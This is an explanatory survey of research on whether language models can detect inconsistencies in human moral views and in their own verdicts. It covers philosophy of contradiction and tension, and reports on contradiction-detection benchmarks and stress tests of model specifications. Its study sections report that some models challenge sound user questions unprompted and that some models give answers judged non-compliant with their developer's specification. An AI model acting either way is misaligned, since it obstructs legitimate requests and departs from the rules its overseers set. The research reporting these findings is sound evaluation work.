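# How well language models detect inconsistencies in human moral views and in their own

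## What counts as a moral inconsistency and how detection is measured

People increasingly bring everyday moral questions, such as who was in the wrong in a family quarrel, to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are built on large language models. People's own answers to such questions are sometimes inconsistent. For example, someone may accept a general principle and a fact that makes it apply to a case, but still judge the case the other way. At least one of those three claims must be false, so finding the inconsistency is a way to improve the person's moral view. A language model might help if it can tell real inconsistencies from apparent ones, but it might also give inconsistent moral verdicts itself. To test either possibility, researchers need to define inconsistency and decide how to count it.

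### Contradiction and tension

A moral inconsistency, or contradiction, is a set of moral claims, together with any factual claims they rely on, that cannot all be true. Here is one:

1. Causing serious suffering for minor pleasure is wrong.
2. Buying factory-farmed meat causes serious suffering for minor pleasure.
3. Buying factory-farmed meat is permissible.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that buying the meat is wrong, and claim 3 denies it. Yet any two of the three are compatible. For example, a person who believed that farm animals feel nothing could accept both the principle and the verdict. The set is therefore inconsistent only if it includes the factual claim, and a detector that only compares claims two at a time should miss the inconsistency.

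Someone who holds all three has to give up at least one, and each choice has defenders, many of whom appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism*. One can reject the principle, or at least deny that it applies to animals, by holding, as the philosophers Carruthers and Hsiao do, that animals lack moral status, so hurting them is not wrong in itself. Anyone who takes this view then has to explain what is wrong with beating a pet when this harms no human.

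The factual claim is easier to doubt than it looks. Nobody in the current literature disputes that industrial farms make animals suffer, but philosophers disagree about whether a single purchase adds to that suffering. Budolfson and others argue that the food system is so large that one person's buying typically has no effect on production. Singer, Norcross and Kagan rely instead on the effect a buyer can reasonably expect the purchase to have. The last way to resolve the inconsistency is to drop the verdict and accept that buying the meat is wrong.

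A person can consistently hold a similar pair of claims, "factory farming is wrong" and "buying factory-farmed meat is permissible", even though they sound contradictory, if that person rejects every premise that would link the two. The philosopher James Rachels dismissed as feeble the objection that there is a logical gap between the claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the objection, on the grounds that getting from wrongful production to wrongful buying takes a further premise. Philosophers disagree about which one. Perhaps buying causes more production, rewards it, or amounts to taking part in it.

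A moral tension is a pair of claims that conflict in some cases but that a person can hold together, for example by adding an exception or ranking one above the other. "Keep your promises" and "miss the coffee date if your child has an emergency" are such a pair, and almost everyone holds both. The philosopher W. D. Ross called the duty to keep a promise a prima facie duty, one that binds unless another duty overrides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) discusses his example, in which the duty to prevent a serious accident overrides a promise.

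The meat and promise examples can have the same logical form. If "keep your promises" means "breaking a promise is always wrong", and missing the coffee date breaks a promise, then judging that missing it is fine produces a contradiction as strict as the one about meat. The examples differ in how the speaker means the principle. People normally mean "keep your promises" as a rule with unspoken exceptions. "Causing serious suffering for minor pleasure is wrong" already includes most of the weighing of suffering against pleasure, in the words "serious" and "minor". Someone could still insist on an exception, but that would amount to revising the principle.

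A more formal test, from the philosopher Ruth Marcus, counts a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* calls this definition plausible. The rules to keep promises and to look after one's children pass the test together. So do a defence lawyer's duties to keep a client's confidences and to be candid with the court, because there could be a world in which clients never commit perjury, although the two duties often conflict in the actual world. A model would therefore be wrong to call the lawyer's duties contradictory, but reporting a tension between them would be correct and possibly useful.

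Even a genuine dilemma, in which two duties bind and neither overrides the other, is not yet a contradiction. Write O(A) for "the agent ought to do A". The contradictory of O(A) is "it is not the case that O(A)", which is a different claim from O(not-A). To derive a contradiction from O(A), O(B) and the impossibility of doing both, one needs two more principles:

- If doing B brings about C, and B is obligatory, then C is obligatory. Doing B means not doing A, so O(B) gives O(not-A).
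- No act is both obligatory and forbidden. So O(A) rules out O(not-A).

This produces a contradiction. But philosophers who believe in genuine dilemmas commonly reject the former principle, so a detector that labels every dilemma contradictory relies on a disputed principle.

### Comparing cases and adjusting principles

Many apparent inconsistencies involve no stated principle. A person judges two similar cases in opposite ways. The verdicts cannot directly contradict each other, since they concern different cases. They conflict only if there is no morally relevant difference between the cases, meaning one that justifies judging them differently.

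In 2012, the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described how people work through such pairs, a process they called moral consistency reasoning. In one of their examples, from Nazi-occupied Norway, a family is nursing Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run, and the mother concludes that they must surrender him to save themselves. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one in hiding. She cannot accept that the Oslo family should give Marius up, sees no relevant difference between the two young men, and changes her mind about Baalsrud.

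The process starts when a person makes quick, intuitive verdicts on two cases. The person notices that the cases look alike but the verdicts differ, and searches for a difference that would explain this, such as how far away the person in need is. If that difference turns out to be morally irrelevant, the person feels the conflict and wants to resolve it. They can either revise the less secure verdict or propose a new difference and invent further cases to test it, which restarts the process.

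The same steps apply to the shopper who thinks one purchase of meat changes nothing. The comparison case is a hypothetical restaurant that holds its chef captive and will operate the same way however many customers come, so eating there changes nothing for the chef. If eating there still seems wrong, then making no difference is not enough to make buying meat permissible, and the shopper needs to identify another difference between the two cases.

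Reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous, adds general principles to the process. A person starts with considered judgments, those made when reasonably well informed, calm and without a personal stake in the answer. The person then looks for principles that fit and explain those judgments, and revises either the judgments or the principles where they conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, which fits principles to the person's initial judgments with only minor changes, from the wide version that Rawls endorsed. In the wide version, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, and may revise any judgment or principle. The shopper might end up with a narrower principle about suffering or with a different diet. *Consistency, common morality, and reflective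 equilibrium* (Brand Ballard, 2003) supposes that common morality is itself inconsistent, in which case a person may have to make extensive revisions.

Neither method determines in advance which claim to give up. This matters for testing detection because a model can correctly point out that the three claims about meat conflict without having a view about which one is false.

### Why logic alone does not find them

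A computer program can check whether a set of claims is consistent once somebody has written out every claim in full. Most of the difficulty comes earlier, in answering the moral questions of whether a principle has exceptions, whether a pleasure is minor and whether two cases differ in a way that matters.

A detector also cannot learn a fixed list of morally relevant differences, because a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make one in another. Rachels described two cases in which a man will inherit a house if his young cousin dies. In one, he finds the boy unconscious in the bath and turns on the tap to drown him. In the other, the water is already running, and he watches the boy drown. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die does not matter morally. The philosopher Shelly Kagan called the mistake of generalizing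 from one pair of cases in this way the additive fallacy. A detector that applied Rachels's conclusion would flag a contradiction in the views of anyone who lets doctors withdraw treatment at a patient's request but forbids them to give a lethal injection, but that person may have a good reason for treating the cases differently.

Existing tests provide little evidence about this ability. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Almost all of them presented scenarios in which the researchers had already picked out the morally relevant features. The survey found only one that required a model to extract those features from raw information.

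### Counting hits, false alarms and changed verdicts

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 sets of claims, 20 of which contain a real contradiction. The model flags 30 sets, including 16 of those 20. Its hit rate, the share of real contradictions that it flags, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The other 14 flags are false alarms, meaning that the claims in those sets are compatible. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 16 out of 30, or 53%. Neither percentage is enough alone. A model that flagged every set would have a perfect hit rate but a precision of 20%. Precision also falls as real contradictions become rarer, even if the model is no more likely to flag a compatible set.

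All three figures depend on knowing which contradictions are real. This is straightforward for the claims about meat, because their wording leaves little room for interpretation. But the label for "keep your promises" depends on whether the tester reads the rule as allowing exceptions, so two careful testers could score the same answer differently.

To measure a model's own consistency, researchers usually ask for a verdict, change the prompt and ask again. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes after a given change to the prompt. It is most informative after a surface change, which alters the wording, order or format but leaves the moral question the same. After a morally relevant change, a new verdict may be correct. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) therefore argue in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that a coherent policy must both keep its verdict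 while the morally relevant features stay the same and respond when they change. A model that condemned every act would have a flip rate of zero but would fail the second requirement.

Language models also vary when nothing changes, because they usually pick their words partly at random. The noise floor is how often a verdict changes when the tester simply repeats the identical prompt, and a flip rate means little until one knows it. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) gives a clear case. Rerunning the same prompts moved the models' choice rates by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on three test sets, while adding one short sentence moved them by 12.3 to 17.7 points. (A choice rate is the share of runs in which a model picks a given option, so opposite flips can cancel out in it.)

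Often the gap between the flip rate and the noise floor is much smaller, so it matters how researchers measure the floor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Small surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, against an average noise floor of 8.3%, which suggests that the edits had no effect on average. The results varied by model, however. GPT-4.1 flipped on 7.3% of edited cases with a floor of 3.9%, and DeepSeek V3 flipped on 8.2% with a floor of 13.4%. The floor is also measured differently from the flips. It counts every conflict on which three identical runs did not all agree, whereas a flip is a single new verdict that differs from the most common of those three. One more identical run would differ from the most common verdict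 less often than the published floor implies, so the edits may have had a small effect.

To separate the effect of wording from chance, Libert and colleagues ran each of five paraphrases of a scenario 100 times and recorded how often the model chose a given action. If its true rate is p for every paraphrase, chance alone gives the five observed rates an expected variance of p(1 − p)/100, which is a standard deviation of 5 percentage points at p = 0.5. They subtracted this variance and treated only the remainder as an effect of wording. A model that tossed a coin under every paraphrase would look perfectly stable by this measure, so they separately scored how far the model's verdicts were from a coin toss.

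### Finding, being and noticing

Finding an inconsistency in a text, giving consistent verdicts and noticing one's own inconsistency are separate abilities, and a good score on one does not establish the others. Professional philosophers routinely look for inconsistencies in arguments, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that arbitrary changes, such as the order of the cases, can sway even their moral judgments. Snoswell and colleagues similarly say that how well a language model understands moral concepts does not predict how well its behaviour conforms to them. Of the papers they surveyed, 28 (41%) checked whether verdicts stayed consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions. Such checks measure a model's own consistency, but not whether it could find a contradiction in somebody else's views.

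A model can be consistent in one setting and inconsistent in another. Libert and colleagues tested nine models, most of them released in 2025 or 2026, in three simulated jobs and combined their measures into a score with a maximum of 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 when it had to decide whether to intervene in a chemical spill, but 0.21 when a customer of a financial service asked about its data policies.

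To notice its own inconsistency, a model must have its earlier answers in its context and treat them as claims to check. Often the earlier answers are missing. For example, a model might tell one user that buying the meat is fine because a single purchase changes nothing, and tell another that eating at the captive chef's restaurant is wrong even though it changes nothing. Neither conversation contains both answers.

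## Tests of whether models spot contradictions in statements they are given

Researchers who write contradictions into a text know the right answers in advance. Most tests of this kind use maps, logic puzzles or factual documents, where people seldom dispute whether two statements contradict each other. The results are relevant to moral views to the extent that checking those views also requires a model to keep track of several claims, work out what follows from them and report when the implications conflict.

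### Maps and logic puzzles

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, described an imaginary map to ten models by stating how far and in what direction each object lay from the next. They gave one more statement than the map needed, and the statements could not all be true. They asked the models to analyse the statements step by step, then give either the position of one object relative to another or the word "INCONSISTENT". Some of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The table also gives each model's error rate on consistent maps described in the same way.

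| Model | Reasoning model | Recognised the contradiction | Errors on consistent maps (east-west / north-south) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | yes | 99% | 0% / 3% |
| o1-mini | yes | 91% | 6% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 58% | 27% / 26% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | yes | 41% | 55% / 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 38% | 81% / 74% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | yes | 31% | 80% / 73% |
| Qwen2-7B | no | 22% | 74% / 84% |
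| GPT-4o | no | 15% | 73% / 72% |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | no | 12% | 83% / 75% |
| Llama-3-8B | no | 9% | 76% / 77% |

Every prompt asked for written steps, so the reasoning models' lead probably comes from their training and not just from writing out the steps. Much of that lead seems to be skill at the task itself, because a model has to add up the directions correctly to see that they clash. GPT-4o got nearly three quarters of the relations wrong even when the map was consistent. But skill does not explain all the differences between models, since DeepSeek-V3 made at least as many errors as GPT-4o and still flagged more than twice as many contradictions.

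These figures are only hit rates, because all 380 prompts were contradictory. The prompts may also all have been about a single contradictory map, since the paper's other imaginary maps have 20 objects, and 20 objects form exactly 380 ordered pairs.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on logic puzzles. A simplified version reads: if A then B, if B then C, if C then D, if D then E, if E then F; A is true; C is false; is F true? The first two rules and A imply C, which contradicts the premise that C is false. No two of the statements directly contradict each other, so a model has to derive C to detect the inconsistency. The real puzzles used random strings in place of letters and added irrelevant rules. Models could answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and the researchers counted only "Indeterminate"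 as correct.

Seven of the models were instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow instructions and usually answer directly. Six of these never gave the correct answer, and the seventh, Mistral Small 3.2, gave it on one of 320 prompts. The nine reasoning models gave it between 7.5% and 72.5% of the time. All seven instruction-tuned models correctly followed consistent chains of 128 steps, so the length of the reasoning does not explain their failures.

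The right answer on the consistent chains was always "True", so a model that answered "True" to anything resembling a chain would get all of those right and all of the contradictions wrong. The instruction-tuned models came close to doing this. The reasoning models' scores are more informative because most of these models rarely went wrong on consistent chains, so their "Indeterminate" answers were usually responses to real contradictions.

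The scoring may also have been harsh. The prompt never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so "True" is defensible. The instruction-tuned models were also limited to 128 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Lin and colleagues told their models they could answer "INCONSISTENT" and still found a large gap between reasoning models and the rest, so the gap does not depend on this ambiguity. Its size for the best current models is unclear, because Islam and colleagues tested no closed commercial systems, and o4-mini, which nearly solved the map task, dates from April 2025.

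### Contradictions planted in documents

People usually express moral views in ordinary prose, so tests on documents are a closer comparison. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, studied systems that search for documents and pass them to a model. They used Claude 3 Sonnet to write contradictions into some sets of documents, then asked four models whether each set contained conflicting information. Of the 1,867 sets, 700 had no planted contradiction.

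The models missed many contradictions but were usually right when they flagged one. Claude 3 Sonnet, told to think step by step, had the best overall accuracy, finding 57% of the contradictions, and 95% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that it flagged about 5% of the compatible sets. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, found 1% of the contradictions when asked for a plain yes or no.

Models were best at spotting contradictions between two documents, of which Llama 3.3 70B caught 89%. No model caught more than 46% of contradictions within a single document. This is somewhat discouraging for checking one person's essay or diary, but some of the difficulty may come from how the researchers made the examples. They inserted a contradictory sentence and then a paragraph elaborating on it, which a reader could take for a correction.

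In the third type, called conditional, any two of the documents are compatible but all three together are not, as with the three claims about factory-farmed meat. Models generally did better on these than on contradictions within one document, but worse than on contradictions between two documents. Two expert annotators reviewed 40 conditional examples and found a contradiction in only 17.

Gokul and colleagues take this as evidence that the contradictions are subtle, but it may equally show that some of them are not contradictions. In one of their illustrations, the Smith family always vacations somewhere tropical in winter, the Smiths enjoy skiing every winter, and they take only one vacation a year, in winter. These statements are consistent if the Smiths ski near home. In another, the first two documents, as printed, give the same description of a painter, and the third adds that he devotes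 his life to a single pursuit. Those three are also consistent. If many of the 320 conditional examples are like this, a model that did not flag them was right, and the low hit rates understate its ability. The problem would be worse with moral claims, where it is even easier to write three sentences that only sound incompatible.

Researchers have also tried to improve on asking a model once whether a whole set of statements is consistent. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) trained a separate network to score sets for consistency, and it outperformed methods based on language models. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) treats a language model as an unreliable judge of consistency. It queries the model about different groups of claims to find a small group responsible for the conflict and to remove as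 few claims as possible. Neither paper dealt specifically with moral claims.

Gokul and colleagues placed the two contradictory documents either near each other in the list or far apart, and most models did about as well or slightly better when the documents were far apart. When Claude 3 Sonnet answered directly, it was 18.8 percentage points more accurate with the documents far apart, but the gap was only 0.7 points when it reasoned step by step. In the logic puzzles of Islam and colleagues, the position of the clashing premise mattered for some models, but in no consistent direction. An 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 caught 90% of contradictions when that premise came last and 55% when it came first, while a 14-billion-parameter version did better when it came first. These differences are rough because each position had only 20 prompts.

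The importance of the contradicted statement has a clearer effect. Nearly all the models that Gokul and colleagues tested were better at detecting contradictions of central statements than of minor ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, found the same in scientific papers. They took 257 papers from AI conferences, mapped how the claims and evidence in each supported one another, and produced 1,164 altered copies, each with one planted contradiction. They then had automated reviewing systems write ordinary reviews, and used OpenAI's o3 to judge whether each review identified the planted error.

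The researchers' own system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and read each paper in several passes, caught more than 70% of the contradictions that undermined a paper's main claim. It wrote four reviews per paper, and a contradiction counted as caught if any of the four found it. The next best system caught about a quarter as many. Some of that difference came from the underlying model, since an older reviewing system improved considerably when the researchers switched it from GPT to Claude. All the systems generally did worse the further a contradiction was from the main claim, counted in links on the map of claims and evidence. These results suggest that a model is more likely to miss a person's moral inconsistency when it lies between two side remarks, as it easily can.

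Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Human raters judged that 34% of 50 sampled contradictions did not flow from the surrounding sentences. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of errors, the same system found only 26% of the errors under a lenient standard and 16% under a strict one. Those papers were mostly in mathematics and theoretical physics, so the subject accounts for some of the drop.

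### Why models carry on regardless

*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested three small models by telling them that John is taller than Mary and that Mary is taller than John, then asking who is taller. All three answered "John". The question presupposes that one of the two people is taller, and the easiest way to name one is to use only one of the statements. Training probably encourages this, because most of the questions a model learns from have answers.

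A model might fail these tests because it misses the contradiction, or because it detects the contradiction and continues anyway. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) reports cases of the second failure, which it calls "logic inertia". GPT-4o received puzzles with premises such as "A implies B", "A" and "not B". In its written reasoning, it often pointed out the inconsistency but still concluded B, because A is true and A implies B. It gave the answer scored as correct on 56% of 800 questions. That figure is hard to interpret because the correct answer to every question about a contradictory set was "False", and a model that relied only on the premise "not B" would also call B false.

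In everyday requests, the bigger problem seems to be that models fail to notice a flaw. In September, *RPCBench* (2026) tested eleven models on requests for recommendations that rested on a flawed premise. On average, the models detected the flaw 52% of the time. When they did, most could usually locate it and choose a sensible response.

Telling a model to check a question's premises first can make it challenge sound questions as well as flawed ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested this instruction on five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, using real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the questions rested on a false assumption. When told to check premises, a model challenged 57% of the sound questions. The models could not reliably tell which premises were bad. When asked directly whether a question was sound, their answers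 ranked a sound question above a flawed one at most 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The models' internal activity contained somewhat more information about whether a premise was flawed than their answers did. Wagner trained simple classifiers, called probes, on this activity, and they ranked the questions correctly 69% to 78% of the time. Using a probe to decide when to apply the premise-checking prompt tripled the share of challenges that were justified. So a model may process a flawed premise differently from a sound one and still answer without challenging it. These models were small, and the larger reasoning models in other tests may make better use of their internal information when they answer.

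Explicit reasoning helps most clearly when the contradiction appears only in what the statements imply. In the puzzles of Islam and colleagues, a model that works through the chain writes down "C is true" and can then compare it with the premise that C is false, while a model that answers directly has no written intermediate result to compare.

Asking models to reason is less dependable. In Gokul and colleagues' document tests, telling models to think step by step raised Claude 3 Sonnet's hit rate from 30% to 57% but cut Llama 3.3 70B's from 54% to 20%. One possible reason is that the written steps may not influence the conclusion, as GPT-4o's habit of noting a contradiction and moving on suggests. Bao and colleagues therefore trained small models to check the premises first and stop if they conflicted. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then solved all the contradictory puzzles held back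 from training. This shows that developers can teach the habit, but because the training and test puzzles came from the same template, it doesn't show how far the habit would carry over to an essay about one's duties to animals.

### Tests on moral claims

Few tests appear to plant contradictions in moral claims and count how many a model finds. The natural material for such tests would be a public collection of inconsistent moral statements by one speaker, with agreed answers, but none seems to be in common use. Papers whose titles suggest this kind of test often measure something else. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) compares what a model internally represents as true with the explanation it gives, and does not test whether models can spot hypocrisy in people. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) used agents running on Gemini, together with human annotators, to translate language models' moral answers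 into logical statements and look for conflicts between them. Its purpose was to measure the consistency of the models that gave the answers, not how well Gemini detects contradictions.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes on open-weight models and found that the models' internal representations of moral dilemmas were only partly built from the values in conflict. Most of the remainder was specific to the conflict, which the paper interprets as a representation of moral tension itself. But Wagner's results are a reason not to infer from this that the models would mention the tension to a user.

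Most conclusions about how well models detect contradictions in moral views are still inferred from tests on other material. The inference is strongest when someone has written out every claim, as with the three claims about meat. The inconsistency there is purely logical and involves far fewer steps than the maps that o4-mini handled almost perfectly in 2025, so strong reasoning models in December 2026 probably don't often miss it when asked to check. The tests on maps and puzzles provide little evidence about ordinary conversation, where a person may not have asked for a check, may have left out the factual claim, or may intend an unstated exception.

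The closest direct evidence comes from *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025), which asked five models released in 2024 whether the conclusion followed in each of 640 short inferences about what people must or may do. This tests entailment, which is related to contradiction because a premise entails a conclusion exactly when the premise and the denial of the conclusion cannot both be true. GPT-4o was right on 84% of the problems, and on 97% when the prompt included one solved example of each pattern, though it may then have been matching the pattern.

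Most of the models made an error that bears directly on clashing duties. They did poorly on the inference from "A is obligatory" to "A is permitted", yet tended to accept the inference from "A is not permitted" to "A is not obligatory". Both inferences are valid because nothing can be both obligatory and not permitted. A model that accepts only one of them treats "A is obligatory" and "A is not permitted" as contradictory in one inference and compatible in the other.

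Some of the apparent errors are due to the wording of the problems. One problem asked whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". The expected answer was yes, but GPT-4o said no because "can choose to" implies that the matter is optional. That is a reasonable reading of the English, so even in very short sentences, a disagreement about what ordinary words mean can look like a logical error.

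Ozeki and colleagues also tested syllogisms, which have the same three parts as the meat example, namely a general principle, a fact and a verdict on a case. Consider these claims:

1. All first-year students are required to submit assignments.
2. Mia is a first-year student.
3. Mia is not required to submit assignments.

Each test gave the models only two claims from such a set, from which they had to infer that the third is false. They did well at concluding from claims 1 and 2 that Mia must submit assignments, but worse at concluding from claims 1 and 3 that she is not a first-year student, even though the same inconsistency underlies both inferences. Whether a model detects such a conflict may therefore depend on which claims it starts from. If someone were reconsidering their views on meat, a model like this would more readily respond "so buying it is wrong" than "so perhaps you doubt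 that the animals suffer", although either conclusion could restore consistency.

Accuracy also depended on what the statements claimed. On the inferences about duties and permissions, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when the statements agreed with common sense, 87% when they contained made-up words, and 72% when they went against common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". Microsoft's Phi-4, however, did best on the statements that went against common sense. If GPT-4o's pattern carries over to newer models, people with unusual moral views will get less reliable checks than people with conventional ones, even though unusual views are often the ones people most want to test.

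People rarely state all their premises, so a model looking for contradictions in their views must often infer the missing ones. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues tested a related skill in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (July 2026). They took arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and rewrote each argument as explicit premises and a conclusion. Twelve models then had to recover either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion, usually with access to the source text.

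The researchers scored the answers with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the expected claims and adds few others. Scores ranged from 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model recovered premises better than conclusions.

Follow-up experiments on five newer models traced much of the reason for these low scores to the format of the answers. Models often listed three to six conclusions when the answer key had one. When the key contained a compound claim, such as that deception and promise-breaking are both wrong, a model might list the two halves separately and get no credit for either. Sometimes a model stated a more general conclusion than the one in the key. The researchers read the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5, which lost points in ways like these, and found no sign that it was refusing to engage with uncomfortable arguments.

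Telling the models how many premises to supply considerably improved their scores on those questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 rising from 0.51 to 0.66 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.52 to 0.68. A short explanation of what counts as an argument also helped most models. With its best prompt, each of the five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68, although choosing that prompt after seeing the results somewhat inflates these scores. When all the models received the same improved instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 kept a clear lead in recovering conclusions.

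It is hard to tell how competent the models are even from the improved scores. The model that scored the answers agreed only moderately with a human rater, and nobody has given the same questions to philosophers, so it is unclear what a good score would be. Telling a model the number of premises in advance also gives it help that it would not get in a conversation. Someone who says that factory farming is wrong but buying its products is fine does not say how many assumptions connect the two claims. If the person holds one assumption and the model suggests six, the model could easily find a contradiction in a view that the person does not have.

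To check whether the models were relying on memory, the researchers removed the source text and left only the premises. The models recovered the conclusions about as well as before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably better. Kierans and colleagues conclude that the models already knew these arguments, which are among the most widely discussed in moral philosophy. The training data will not, however, include a person's private reasons for thinking that a particular promise no longer binds them.

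## Conflicts that models find in written moral principles

Nobody knows how many conflicts there are in a document that wasn't written to test models. People can check the conflicts a model reports to measure its precision, but they can't measure its hit rate.

Much of the research on such documents concerns model specifications, in which AI developers write down the principles their models should follow. Like a thoughtful person's moral views, specifications combine broad principles with exceptions and verdicts on particular cases, and are meant to be consistent. Unlike most people's views, they are written out at length.

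Models can miss conflicts between rules when they only read the rules. In an example from *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), researchers showed Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 a set of rules for writing computer code and asked which rules conflicted with a new one. Neither model named the conflicting rule in any of its five attempts. Running the code exposed the conflict, because a recorded input that used to produce 29.75 now produced an error. The equivalent test for moral principles is to apply them to a concrete case and see whether any response satisfies them all.

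### Stress-testing a specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, did this on a large scale. They used 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", that earlier researchers had extracted from real conversations with Claude. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and asked Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 to invent user requests that would force an assistant to trade one value off against the other. The models also rewrote requests so that the user strongly favoured one of the two values. In one scenario, a user wants a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

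This produced over 410,000 usable scenarios. Twelve models then answered them: five from OpenAI, five Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each of the two values in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing the value (scored 0) to strongly favouring it (scored 6). A model then matched each real answer to the closest description.

The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and used the larger result as their measure of disagreement, with a cutoff of 1.5 for high disagreement. If five models score 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 on one value, for example, the standard deviation is about 1.8, which is above the cutoff. A standard deviation of 1.5 guarantees that at least two models are 3 or more points apart. That gap could mean that one model favours the value and another opposes it, or only that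 one takes an extreme position and another is neutral.

To connect disagreement with conflicts in a document, Zhang and colleagues checked the five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's published specification, the Model Spec. They gave the entire specification to three model judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which rated each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. They flagged an answer if at least two judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

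The judges flagged all five OpenAI models' answers in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues say that all five models break their own specification in these scenarios, although some flags may only mean that a judge found the specification unclear. They argue that when models try very different answers and none complies, probably no answer could.

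Disagreement alone is weak evidence of a contradiction. In the other 90.3% of high-disagreement scenarios, at least two judges accepted at least one of the five answers, so by their reading it was possible to follow the specification. The models often differed because the specification left them room to choose. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, and the judges accepted every answer.

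The percentages are also weak evidence of how often conflicts arise in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every scenario to contain one. Forcing a choice can create the appearance of a conflict. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values in the abstract and allowed them to answer "depends" or "equal preference". The models gave one of these answers at least 48% of the time, and some always did. Similarly, a person who thinks the choice between honesty and kindness depends on the case may choose differently on different days if made to pick one.

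### A contradiction or an ambiguity?

The clearest contradiction that Zhang and colleagues report is between the principle "assume best intentions" and the restrictions on unsafe content. The two conflict when a user asks for information that could be dangerous but might also have a legitimate research use. Providing the information risks enabling harm, but the researchers say that a model that refuses fails to assume good intentions. They call such cases "fundamental logical inconsistencies" in the specification.

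Whether the principles conflict depends on what "assume best intentions" requires. It could mean that the model should believe the user's purpose is legitimate unless there is evidence otherwise. A model can believe this and still refuse, just as a pharmacist can believe a customer is honest and still not sell them a controlled drug without a prescription. The pharmacist's rule exists because of other customers. On this reading, a polite refusal satisfies both principles.

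The principle could instead mean that the model must answer exactly as it would if it knew the purpose was legitimate. That reading would conflict with a ban on the information, but Zhang and colleagues note that the specification's list of restricted content does not include the risks in these scenarios. The principles contradict each other only if a reader chooses the stricter meaning of one and the broader scope of the other. The example is therefore better described as an ambiguity, or as a moral tension that the specification does not resolve.

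The Model Spec resolves many other tensions by ranking its principles. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that most are guidelines, which users and developers can override within limits set by platform-level rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which lists the principles with their ranks, reports that "No topic is off limits" is only a guideline and has an explicit exception for the safety rules. A model would therefore be wrong to report a contradiction between that guideline and a ban on dangerous instructions.

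Ranking does not obviously help with "assume best intentions", which Zhang and colleagues describe as a platform-level principle. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI suggests using the preamble when it is unclear how to apply the specification. But the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), opens by listing both empowering users and preventing serious harm among its goals, and these two goals conflict when someone asks for risky information.

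Another of the researchers' examples is more clearly an ambiguity. An internet company asks whether it should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. One OpenAI model emphasised fairness and another emphasised the market, and the judges found that both had departed from the principles "assume an objective point of view" and "don't have an agenda". Zhang and colleagues reply that a truly neutral position may not exist. Even if they are right, an answer that set out both considerations and left the decision to the company would be much more neutral than either of these.

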